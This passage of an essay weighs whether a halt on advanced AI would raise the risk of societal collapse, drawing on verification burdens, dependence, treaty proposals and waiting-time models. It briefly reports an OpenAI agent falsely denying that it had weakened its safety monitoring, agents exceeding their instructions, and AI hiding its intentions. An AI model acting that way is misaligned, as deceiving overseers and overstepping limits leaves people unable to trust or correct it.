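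In 2025 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, used an AI tool from Stanford University to search the city's enormous legal code for every report that officials had to write. It found nearly 500, and Chiu proposed dropping or changing more than a third of them. Atreides argues that people can't safely simplify a system they no longer understand. If AI can read the whole system and find the parts that nobody needs, then people don't really have to choose between simplifying and using AI. Somebody still has to vote for the cuts, though, and that is harder for programs with many defenders, such as farm subsidies, than for old reports.

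AI has also had some success in helping people who disagree find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that groups of British people with different political views preferred an AI mediator's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and that the groups ended up less divided. But nobody in the experiment stood to lose anything, whereas the states that share the Colorado River would have to give up water.

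Forecasting is a more promising aid to government, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute still rated the best human forecasters ahead of the best models, but the gap was closing, and the institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Good forecasts would help governments follow Pabo's suggestion to monitor the side effects of new technology. However, a forecast about 2040 can't be checked until then.

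### When output outruns checking

Growth in the number of scientific papers has already added to the work of checking them. Scientists post new papers on arXiv, a free server whose moderators screen each submission. By September 2026, monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363. On 1 October the server limited each person to two a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which announced the limit, called it a stopgap in response to AI and complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education then reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. That isn't very surprising, since the limit doesn't affect the many people who submit only one paper a month.

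More papers could be a good thing. Suppose that 16,000 of 20,000 papers a month used to be worth reading, and that 20,000 of 40,000 are now. Science has gained 4,000 useful papers a month, but a reader now has to open an average of two papers to find a useful one, up from 1.25. Unless arXiv finds more moderators, each also has half as long for every paper. Past some point, the searching takes more time than the extra papers are worth.

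There was also little spare capacity for checking to begin with. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

A society can respond to such a flood with more reviewers, more rules or better tools. The first two follow Tainter's pattern of adding complexity to deal with a problem, in this case one that an earlier solution caused. Better tools might ease the burden. Lean has made checking the logic of a proof almost effortless, so mathematicians can accept a long AI-written proof without reading every line, though they must still check that the formal statement means what they think it does. Tools like this would make premise (4) much more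 plausible for other fields if anyone could build them, but it is hard to imagine one for a pension reform.

Criminals hardly need to check their work, because an attacker can ignore 999 failures in a thousand attempts if one succeeds, while a hospital has to stop them all. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models. According to Nippon.com, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches probably involved AI.

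The centre also said that the attacks were not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. So these attacks alone are unlikely to cause a breakdown. But every small business and town council now has extra maintenance to do, because it has to keep up that standard of security just to be as safe as it was in the summer. AI can do some of this work, but using it to stop AI attacks leaves society no better off than before.

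### Electricity and crowds of agents

Energy is the ultimate burden in Tainter's theory, but AI's projected use of it is less dramatic than Hagens's warnings suggest. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase, or nearly 400 terawatt-hours, which is more than the United Kingdom uses but only about 1 percent of the world's electricity. The strain is mostly local, in places like Texas and Northern Virginia, where companies want to build far more data centres than the grid can supply.

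Electricity use is doubling even as the price of a given level of AI performance drops 13-fold a year, because people use far more of a thing when it gets cheap. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the world could soon have up to nearly 2 billion AI agents if they ran on cheap models. Falling prices therefore don't guarantee a falling burden. If AI became 13 times cheaper and people used 20 times as much, they would spend about 50% more.

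So many agents would also have to cooperate. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings in which people share a resource. The group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. This is the tragedy of the commons, and agents may well make it worse by tirelessly pursuing each owner's interest.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when their aims don't conflict. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents running on the same model each chose where to send a request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on one OpenAI model completed 6 on average. Because the agents had identical information, they could easily make the same choice and get in each other's way. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving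 all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Groups running on a Google model improved even more with different numbers, but agents running on an Anthropic model kept making the same choice whatever number they received.

The remedy in that experiment required almost no extra resources. If a few simple rules are enough to coordinate large numbers of agents, as traffic lights coordinate drivers, and they may be, agents could do much of a society's work with little extra organisation. It would be worse if every new use needed its own rules and monitoring. Some monitoring will be necessary in either case, since agents repeatedly went beyond their instructions in 2026.

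### How a society comes to depend on AI

A society can become dependent on AI without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a benefits office has 100 clerks who handle 10,000 cases a month. With AI, ten clerks can do the job, so the other ninety leave and the office stops training new ones. Because the office is coping easily, Parliament adds rules and exceptions that no clerk could apply unaided. The caseload grows to 20,000. If the AI then fails for a month, ten clerks working at the old speed can handle at most 1,000 cases, a twentieth of the caseload. Before it adopted AI, the office was less efficient but didn't face this risk.

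Girard and colleagues give three reasons why such changes are hard to reverse, which they call ratchet effects. People arrange their lives around a tool until they can hardly deal with a bank or a government without it. A network becomes more useful as more people join, so the alternatives lose their users. Leaders who want to stay popular don't dismantle things that make life comfortable. Their evidence concerns computers and smartphones, but the same reasoning applies to other technologies, and an AI that makes decisions could leave people with fewer skills to fall back on than a smartphone does.

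There is some evidence that skills fade with AI use. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that experienced doctors at four Polish clinics found growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before they began using AI to help spot them. Afterward, when the same doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 22 percent. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

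Dependence isn't always a reason to refuse a technology. Samarajiva quotes Plato's story of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. The king may have been right, and governments came to rely completely on written records. This rarely did them much harm, because a literate society has thousands or millions of people who can write, and the materials are cheap. AI relies on far fewer suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm prints most of those chips. Chips also wear out. In this respect AI is less like writing than like the grain ships that fed the city of Rome. Those ships served Rome well for centuries, until the Vandals took Carthage.

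So premise (4) can be true and a society can still end up in more danger. Fossil fuels have been an enormous benefit, and losing them suddenly would be a disaster. A society that grows to fit an offset has nothing in reserve if the offset disappears, and AI could disappear because of a war over Taiwan or a failure in a model that everyone uses. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would also lose control over the institutions that no longer need them. An advocate of advanced AI could rightly answer that spare chips, several competing suppliers and trained human staff would greatly reduce the danger of a sudden loss. But these safeguards also add complexity that somebody has to pay for, and the office with ten clerks got rid of its reserve because it looked like waste.

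### How to tell relief from load

Most studies of AI measure only the work it saves. A better measure would be

net relief = work saved − checking and correction − new work that AI causes − upkeep of the machines

Suppose AI saves the staff of a council 1,000 hours a week. They spend 300 of those hours checking its drafts and 150 fixing mistakes that got through. Residents use AI too, and their longer and more frequent complaints take up another 350. If the computing and security cost as much as 100 hours of work, the council saves 100 hours overall. Staff surveyed about how much time AI saves them would still report 1,000. This may partly explain why British officials said they were saving 26 minutes a day while one department could find no gain in productivity.

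Governments could measure most of these terms by introducing AI in randomly chosen offices a year before the rest. They would compare the total cost of each settled case, the size of the backlog, and how often appeals overturn decisions. If the early offices settled more cases for less money, and appeals overturned no more of their decisions, that would be good evidence that AI eased the burden. If each case took less time but the backlog grew, that would suggest AI was bringing in work faster than it cleared it.

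For a whole economy, an especially informative measure would be the share of AI spending that goes on defence against other people's AI, including security, fraud detection and the screening of papers, job applications and legal claims. If that share is small and steady, most of what AI does is a real gain, but if it climbs towards a half, much of the apparent benefit cancels out.

None of these figures would show whether an office depends on AI, because an office that can't work without it may perform excellently while the AI is running. A hospital or tax office could test its dependence by turning off its AI for one planned day each year, as some hospitals already do with their computer records, and measuring how much of its normal work it managed and how long it took to catch up.

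## What a halt would take away, and for how long

Most proposals for a halt would stop companies from building more capable AI systems but leave existing ones running, whereas a hospital that switches off its AI for a day gives up systems it already uses. Premise (5), that a halt would raise the chance of collapse, therefore depends on what only the unbuilt systems could do, how long they stay unbuilt, and what damage the halt itself does.

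### What the proposals would stop

Yudkowsky and Soares published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* with their book to illustrate what governments could sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed version by MIRI's policy researchers. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require official approval for runs of more than 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster would make slow progress.

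Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow, so nobody could legally train another like it in the same way. But people could keep using existing models. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would also permit narrow AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

These exemptions depend on existing AI being safe to run. Scher and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that if a model could already cause a catastrophe, or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Since then, the best models have answered questions that specialists had been unable to answer for half a century, so a treaty signed today might have to restrict some of what people already use, and one signed in 2028 would probably have to restrict more.

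Tens of thousands of people signed a much shorter demand in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. A government could meet this demand and leave nearly all AI in use today alone.

The most prominent proposal of 2026 is an American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

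Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* may ban more than Casar intends. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which some existing models arguably do already. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", one of which is the capacity to deceive people. The OpenAI agent that falsely denied weakening its safety monitoring would arguably qualify. Depending on how strict the regulator is, the bill could therefore take away systems that people rely on now, or take away nothing.

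Sanders's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. It has no fixed end date. The bill is a poor option for someone who fears both AI and societal breakdown, because it would limit how many people could use existing models without preventing companies from training more dangerous ones in the data centres they already have.

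None of these proposals is close to taking effect. The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a joint American and Chinese slowdown, but neither government seemed interested (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). By November Xi was calling for cooperation on safety, while Trump still rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

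### Whether existing or specialised AI would be enough

Vaccine design doesn't need a general AI system. In 2022 South Korea approved a Covid vaccine based on a protein that researchers at the University of Washington had designed with specialised software. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10^21 operations to train, which is below even the lower limit in MIRI's treaty. ESM3, a larger protein model from 2024, took slightly more than 10^24, so its developers would have needed an exemption. A six-month wait for an exemption during an epidemic could do a lot of harm, but the length of the wait would depend on how officials ran the halt.

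Electricity grids already depend on specialised software to forecast demand and choose which power stations run. Investigators of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal found that the voltage had surged and that power stations had not done enough to bring it down. Spain's regulator then approved a long-delayed rule that lets wind and solar farms help control the voltage. Engineers had already proposed that rule, even if better AI might have recommended it sooner.

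Tax offices can also do a lot with narrow tools. In a trial in nine French departments, officials used image-recognition software on aerial photographs to find about 20,000 undeclared swimming pools, which brought in nearly €10 million. Reading tax law is more general work, but existing language models can do much of it. The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm, and the government resigned over this in 2021. A more capable model might have made fewer mistakes, but the parents mainly needed officials who would listen to them.

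The effect on treaty verification is less certain, partly because a halt would itself be a new treaty to verify. Seismometers and fairly simple software can detect nuclear tests, but nobody has a proven way to check remotely what an AI chip is computing, so Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access at first. More advanced AI might help engineers invent a better method. But both governments would have to trust it, and they are more likely to trust a simple device that each can take apart than an AI that neither understands.

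So existing and specialised AI would probably be enough for most of this work. The benefits that opponents of a pause fear losing are often of this kind too. R Street Institute's 2023 article *Stop the AI Pause* lists benefits such as detecting strokes and cancer early and controlling fusion reactors. Both can use specialised systems, which MIRI's treaty would allow.

The larger loss would be in research. If each advance takes more researchers than the last, AI that can do research is the best prospect for supplying the extra work, and a long halt would keep its ability near today's level. Nobody can know which discoveries would be missing after fifty years, or whether one of them would have stopped a disaster. Premise (5) is therefore probably true of a halt lasting decades, though most of the loss would be slower growth rather than breakdown.

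### Protective tools first

Some people want to speed up the tools that protect a society while delaying general AI systems. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has promoted a version of this approach called "d/acc" since 2023. The d stands mainly for defence. Governments taking this approach might pay for faster vaccine development, screening of DNA orders and more secure software, and restrict autonomous general AI much as Aguirre proposes.

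Scher and colleagues doubt that defences are enough. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may have AI that can break into power stations before anyone has used AI to secure them. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but not against combining it with a halt. MIRI's treaty would allow most of the defensive tools.

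Keeping the two kinds of AI apart is harder. A model that finds security holes for engineers to repair can also find them for a thief, and it has to be good at programming in general. The two kinds are easier to separate in biology and on the power grid than in software. Funding is also a problem. Investors pay for general systems because millions of customers will use them, but a vaccine against a disease that doesn't exist yet has no customers, so taxpayers would have to fund it. Still, most of these tools would be worth having even without a halt, and the more of them a society has, the less a halt adds to its background risk.

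As a compromise, Bostrom would develop AI quickly until it could do the work of a general system, then pause briefly before using it at full scale. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It would give up fewer of the benefits than a halt, but it requires building the systems that MIRI thinks nobody should build.

### Whether a temporary halt would end

In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. His main reason is that the law might require companies to prove that new systems are safe. He doubts that anyone could meet that standard in six months or even in decades, because no test will fully reassure people who fear that AI could hide its intentions. Each extra year would also make ending the halt more frightening, because people would expect a bigger jump in capability.

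Bostrom suggests that a halt could also go on indefinitely because people keep postponing AI, just as someone who has decided to swim may stand beside the cold water thinking "not today", and think the same the next day. He expects competition among countries to prevent this, but he is less confident if one international body makes the decision.

MIRI's treaty would create such a body. The signatories would hold a review conference every three years, but both the United States and China would have to agree to any fundamental change, so either could prolong the halt by refusing. Either could also withdraw with a year's notice, during which the other signatories could act to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence.

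Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, compares this with housing in California. He thinks people a century ago would have said that only a "hypercompetent police state" could stop people from building houses, yet California has nearly done so with ordinary rules. Barnett replied that the idea was already familiar in 1926, when the Supreme Court upheld zoning and many people worried about where it would lead. His more important objection was that a ban on AI fails if somebody trains it in Switzerland, while California's rules still work if people build houses in Nevada. Alexander answered that he is still surprised by how easily governments ban things just by making them annoying. He doesn't expect this to hold back AI for decades, but given the precedents he won't rule it out.

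The main reason to doubt that a halt could last is that AI may need less and less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for the same ability by two thirds each year. If that continued, a single H100 chip could do in three years what 16 can do now. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so an ordinary home computer could match those 16 chips after about five years. Inspectors can't watch every home computer, which is why MIRI's treaty would restrict research on AI methods as well as training.

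Barnett concludes that holding AI back for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. If he is right, a halt under ordinary governments would end before it deprived people of AI for generations, and his warning about permanence matters less for premise (5). The danger of a very long halt comes mainly from the case Alexander describes, in which tedious rules slow progress in chips and methods so much that cheap AI never arrives. That seems possible but unlikely, because every large country would have to keep such rules for decades even though it expected to get rich by dropping them.

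### How earlier restraints turned out

No American reactor that has produced electricity began construction between 1978 and 2013. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission had forecast that nuclear power would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but the actual share was about a fifth. Regulation was only part of the reason, since demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Coal supplied much of the difference, which did some harm. The economist Edson Severnini found in 2017 that after two nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley shut down in 1985, coal plants there produced more power and more pollution, which may have lowered the weight of newborn babies nearby. Yet American income per person rose by well over half between 1978 and 2013.

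Germany went further and closed working reactors. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest reactors, and by April 2023 Germany had closed them all. Barnett cites this as a temporary measure that became permanent, but a 2002 law had already provided for a complete nuclear exit, which the government had postponed only a few months before the accident. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the first closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or at most about a quarter of one percent of Germany's income, mostly through deaths from the pollution of the coal plants that replaced them. When Russia cut off Germany's gas in 2022, Germany kept its last three reactors open for a few extra months and avoided widespread blackouts.

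Many countries banned human cloning after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, and no birth of a cloned child has been confirmed. The bans have taken little away, partly because few people wanted a clone. Some researchers had hoped to use cloned embryos to make cells that matched a patient's own, but in 2007 other researchers found a way to make similar cells from skin.

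CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world when governments signed a treaty to restrict them in 1987. A study for the Canadian government ten years later estimated the cost of replacing them at $235 billion up to 2060 and the benefits at about twice that, not counting some 330,000 deaths from skin cancer that the treaty would prevent. Some factories in eastern China later broke the rules, but monitoring stations detected the extra gas, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted.

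Restraints don't always last. Biologists stopped certain experiments on combining DNA in 1974 and resumed them within about two years, under safety guidelines. Even in Barnett's example of above-ground nuclear tests, the moratorium of 1958 broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the treaty banning such tests came two years later.

None of these restraints led to anything like a breakdown, and where economists have measured the costs, they are small for a whole society. But in each case people had a substitute, such as coal, natural gas or another refrigerant. If AI can replace human labour in general, as Barnett expects, nothing else would do the same job. The record is good evidence that a society can give up one valuable technology, but weaker evidence about giving up one that might speed up most others.

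### Harm from the act of halting

Bostrom suggests that a pause could backfire by causing a recession that makes people see the world as a contest over limited resources. A halt could cause such a recession through the financial markets. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Those qualities make it easier for financial trouble to spread. The Bank also warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

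If governments announced a halt, companies could still sell access to existing models and would save the cost of training bigger ones. But share prices would fall, because investors have also paid for the profits of future models that would now never be built. Households that own shares would have less wealth and spend less, and companies would cancel orders for chips and buildings. Lenders who had financed data centres for weaker firms might not get their money back, and banks unsure who had lost the most would lend less to everyone.

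A halt could set off a stock market crash and a severe recession. The economist Gita Gopinath estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the one in 2000 would destroy about $20 trillion of American household wealth and take about two percentage points off growth. Those losses would be claims on future income, and society would break down only if it also lost the institutions and skills that produce that income. After the crash of 2008, American unemployment reached 10 percent, but the courts, hospitals and power stations kept working. The Depression was far worse and helped Hitler rise to power, so a crash can start a chain of events that ends in disaster. Central banks can make that much less likely by lending freely, and governments can do so by phasing in the limits on AI over a few years.

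Only part of this harm counts against a halt, because the crash will come anyway if AI fails to deliver the expected profits. Each further year of borrowing also increases the financial losses that a later halt would cause.

Bostrom also worries that a strong control apparatus would push the future in a totalitarian direction. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and the tracking of researchers, but expect superintelligence to concentrate power far more. They think the research restrictions would directly affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people, which is far from a police state. But if someone discovered a training method that needed much less computing power, governments would have to choose between extending surveillance to ordinary computers and giving up the halt.

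MIRI's treaty would also allow countries to attack facilities that are developing superintelligence, as a last resort or in an emergency. The Executive Council would review whether the attack was justified, but its first members would be the United States and China, and its decisions must be unanimous. If one of them attacked the other, either could block a ruling. A war between nuclear powers could cause societal collapse within days, so this seems the most serious side effect, though both countries would know the risk before they signed.

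AI capability could also jump when a halt ends. If better methods kept cutting the computation needed for a given result by two thirds a year, a company could get about 243 times as much from the same chips after a five-year pause in training. MIRI's treaty would reduce the jump by restricting research on methods and chips, while a simple ban on large training runs would not. Bostrom thinks such side effects are smallest when a leading developer slows down by itself, because that needs no inspectors and ends when a rival catches up, but he puts the current lead at only a few months.

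### What would change each side's mind

Experiments could test part of the disagreement. Health officials and grid engineers could run the same simulated emergencies with the newest models, with models a year or two older, and with specialised tools only. If the older models and the tools saved nearly as many simulated lives as the newest models, opponents of a halt should worry less about freezing AI at its present level. If each new generation did far better than the last, supporters should accept that a long freeze would be dangerous.

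Opponents who fear a permanent halt might accept a treaty that lapses every five years unless governments vote to renew it. Arms treaties with an end date do expire, as the last one between the United States and Russia did. Supporters could reasonably object that the treaty might lapse during an unrelated dispute, when it was most needed.

Supporters of a halt should reconsider if inspectors begin asking to search homes, or if safety researchers find after several years that they can learn little more without newer models. Opponents should reconsider if governments slow AI development for a year or two and markets, hospitals and laboratories adjust without much trouble.

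## Weighing the risk of waiting against the risk of going ahead

Premise (6) is that the added chance of collapse outweighs the AI risk that a halt avoids. Testing it requires estimating how likely each danger is and judging how bad each would be. The probabilities people have offered are little better than guesses, but simple models can show which guesses matter most and how long a delay they would justify.

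### What the estimates cover

In 2023, Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, and the chance of death or Venezuelan-style ruin within a century without AI at more than 50 percent. The second figure is higher, but it doesn't establish premise (6) because it includes ruin that most people would survive. If one in ten of the disasters he fears were an extinction, the chance of extinction without AI would be about 5 percent, a quarter of his figure for AI.

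The two figures also cover different periods. The 50 percent risk builds up over a hundred years, so if the rate is constant, a five-year pause carries only about a 3.4 percent risk. The 20 percent risk comes with the arrival of advanced AI, whenever that is.

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are easier to compare because they all cover the same century and the same outcome, existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and unrecoverable collapse. Ord put the risk at 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. All the risks other than AI come to about 9 percent over the century, or slightly less than 0.1 percent a year. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

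In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 6 percent chance of extinction from any cause. Forecasters with strong records on other questions put those chances at 0.38 and 1 percent. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording.

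Very little evidence supports any of these numbers. No industrial civilization has ever died out, so there is no past rate to use, and the forecasters earned their good records on questions that resolved within a few years. They also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but in the tournament the median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median strong forecaster in 2035. The institute later found that participants who feared extinction more had been neither more nor less accurate on the questions resolved by then, so track records don't show whom to believe.

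Discussion doesn't seem to help much either. The institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical discuss the question for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent.

### A rule for how long to wait

In a footnote, Bostrom describes a minimal model that Binder published in 2021 for weighing background risk against transition risk. A version of it needs three numbers: the background risk per year (h), the transition risk if advanced AI arrived today (p), and the rate at which safety research reduces that transition risk (g). Assume that a successful launch ends the background risk for good.

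After a wait of t years, the transition risk has fallen to p·e^(−gt). The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p·e^(−gt))

Call the transition risk that remains at any moment q. Waiting another year loses h × (1 − q), the chance that a disaster strikes first and spoils a launch that would have worked. It gains g × q, the risk that a year of research removes. The gain is larger until q falls to

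h / (g + h)

Suppose the transition to advanced AI would carry a probability p of catastrophe if it happened now, that this risk falls at a continuous rate g per year, and that waiting carries a constant risk h per year of a separate catastrophe. The chance of avoiding both is highest if the launch happens when the transition risk has fallen to h/(g + h). If the transition risk is already lower than that, waiting makes things worse. Otherwise the best delay is (1/g) × ln(p(g + h)/h) years.

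The table starts with Alexander's figures, which are 20 percent for AI and a background risk of 0.69 percent a year.

| Background risk per year (h) | Safety progress per year (g) | Launch when transition risk reaches | Best delay if it starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69% | 10% | 6.5% | 11 years |
| 0.69% | 2% | 25.7% | none |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 30 years |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4.8% | 72 years |
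| 0.069% | 10% | 0.7% | 34 years |

In the first row, an 11-year delay raises the chance of coming through safely from 80 to 86.5 percent. A 31-year delay brings it back to 80 percent, and a 50-year delay lowers it to 71 percent. So someone who accepts these estimates should support a pause of about a decade but oppose a 50-year halt.

Slower research can make the best delay either shorter or longer. In the second row, each year of waiting adds more background risk than research removes from the risk of going ahead, so the best delay is zero. In the fourth row, the background risk is low enough that even slow research is worth waiting for, and the best delay is very long because the research is slow.

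In the first two rows, everything Alexander fears counts as extinction. In the last row, it all counts as collapse, and a collapse counts as a tenth as bad as extinction, perhaps because the survivors would probably rebuild. Dividing the background risk by ten roughly accounts for this, and it triples the best delay from 11 years to 34.

An early delay also adds less risk if the background risk grows over time. Alexander expects most of the troubles he describes to take a few generations to reach crisis level. If the yearly risk started at zero and rose steadily to give the same 50 percent total over the century, the first ten years would carry a total risk of about 0.7 percent, compared with 6.7 percent at a constant rate. The best delay would be about 20 years instead of 11. But the later decades would be more dangerous than under a constant rate, and each added year of delay would carry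 more risk than the one before.

The assumption that advanced AI ends the background risk strengthens the case for haste. If AI removed only half of that risk, people would face the other half whether they waited or not, so only the removable half would count against waiting. With Alexander's figures and 10 percent safety progress, the best delay would rise from 11 years to 18. Evidence that AI adds to the burden of complexity therefore also supports a longer wait.

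How long to wait depends mainly on how large the AI risk is compared with the background risk, so people who disagree widely about the size of the danger can still favor similar delays. At 10 percent safety progress, Ord's figures imply a wait of about 24 years. The figures from the tournament's experts imply about 21 years and those from its strong forecasters about 16, if we subtract each group's AI risk from its total risk to get the background risk. But the strong forecasters think AI is about fifty times less dangerous than Alexander does. With their figures, waiting would raise the chance of survival only from about 99.6 to 99.8 percent. Almost any benefit of having advanced AI sooner, such as curing diseases, could outweigh a gain that small.

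The rule also shows why a frightened government might go ahead when humanity as a whole should wait. A government that sees a 3 percent chance each year of losing a war, and thinks advanced AI would protect it, faces its own background risk of at least 3 percent a year. If safety work cut the transition risk by 10 percent a year, the government would launch once that risk fell to about 23 percent. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 30 percent to 20 percent could therefore lead the government to launch when everyone else would be better off if it waited.

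### What ordinary deaths do to the calculation

In Bostrom's 2026 model, the main cost of delay is that people go on dying. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and disease, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the chance that AI kills everyone is x, launching it now raises life expectancy as long as

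(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. This compares launching now with never launching, and most of the result comes from the enormous lifespan. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. His formula is almost the same as the waiting rule, but it replaces the yearly background risk with each person's yearly chance of dying, which he sets at 2.5 percent. With a transition risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, he calculates a best delay of 8.1 months. The waiting rule gave 30 years for the same transition risk and a background risk of 0.1 percent.

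Ordinary deaths account for nearly all of that difference. Bostrom bases the 2.5 percent on present life expectancy and adds nothing for the risk of societal collapse. Adding a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction would shorten his delay from about eight months to about four. So the model hardly bears on premise (6), since the delay would be nearly as short if societies never collapsed.

The 2.5 percent annual death rate is also too high for the next few years. Held constant, it gives the right average lifespan, but people mostly die when they are old. Bostrom says that about 170,000 people die each day, which is roughly 0.76 percent of the world's population a year. Putting that rate into his formula raises the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. The best delay is actually slightly shorter than that because the people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age. These numbers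 therefore support waiting about a decade, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

Bostrom's other adjustments matter less. If people care 3 percent less about each further year into the future, the best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay drops to zero. Raising the initial transition risk from 20 to 50 percent has a larger effect, giving a delay of 9.4 years in the basic model. Old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so a government that gave priority to the worst off would launch sooner.

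Medical progress without superintelligence would greatly weaken the case for haste. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most people could expect to live long enough to benefit. A halt that exempted medical AI, as MIRI's treaty would, would not necessarily prevent such a breakthrough. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely one is.

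The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" when researchers can first study a finished system instead of guessing what it will be like. The risk might fall very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then more and more slowly. He bases his "swift to harbor, slow to berth" policy on this: in most versions of his model, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years once the system is finished.

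### Existing people and future generations

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's paper for leaving out everyone not yet born. Bostrom says in the paper that he considers only existing people and that his analysis supports no particular policy. Häggström calls this a kind of "deniability clause", because Bostrom can disown the reckless conclusions while readers act on them. When commenters raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the focus on existing people as correct, and that he wanted to examine one part of a complicated ethical question at a time. That is a normal way to do philosophy, but his paper also ends with a slogan about moving quickly, which policymakers are more likely to remember than his caveats.

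Häggström also thinks the model leaves out what living people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom does allow for caution. He notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, and one version of his model gives each extra year of life less value than the last. But even with the caution that version assumes, a person who didn't discount the future would accept a 93 percent chance of death for a life of 1,400 years, which is hard to believe of anyone in good health.

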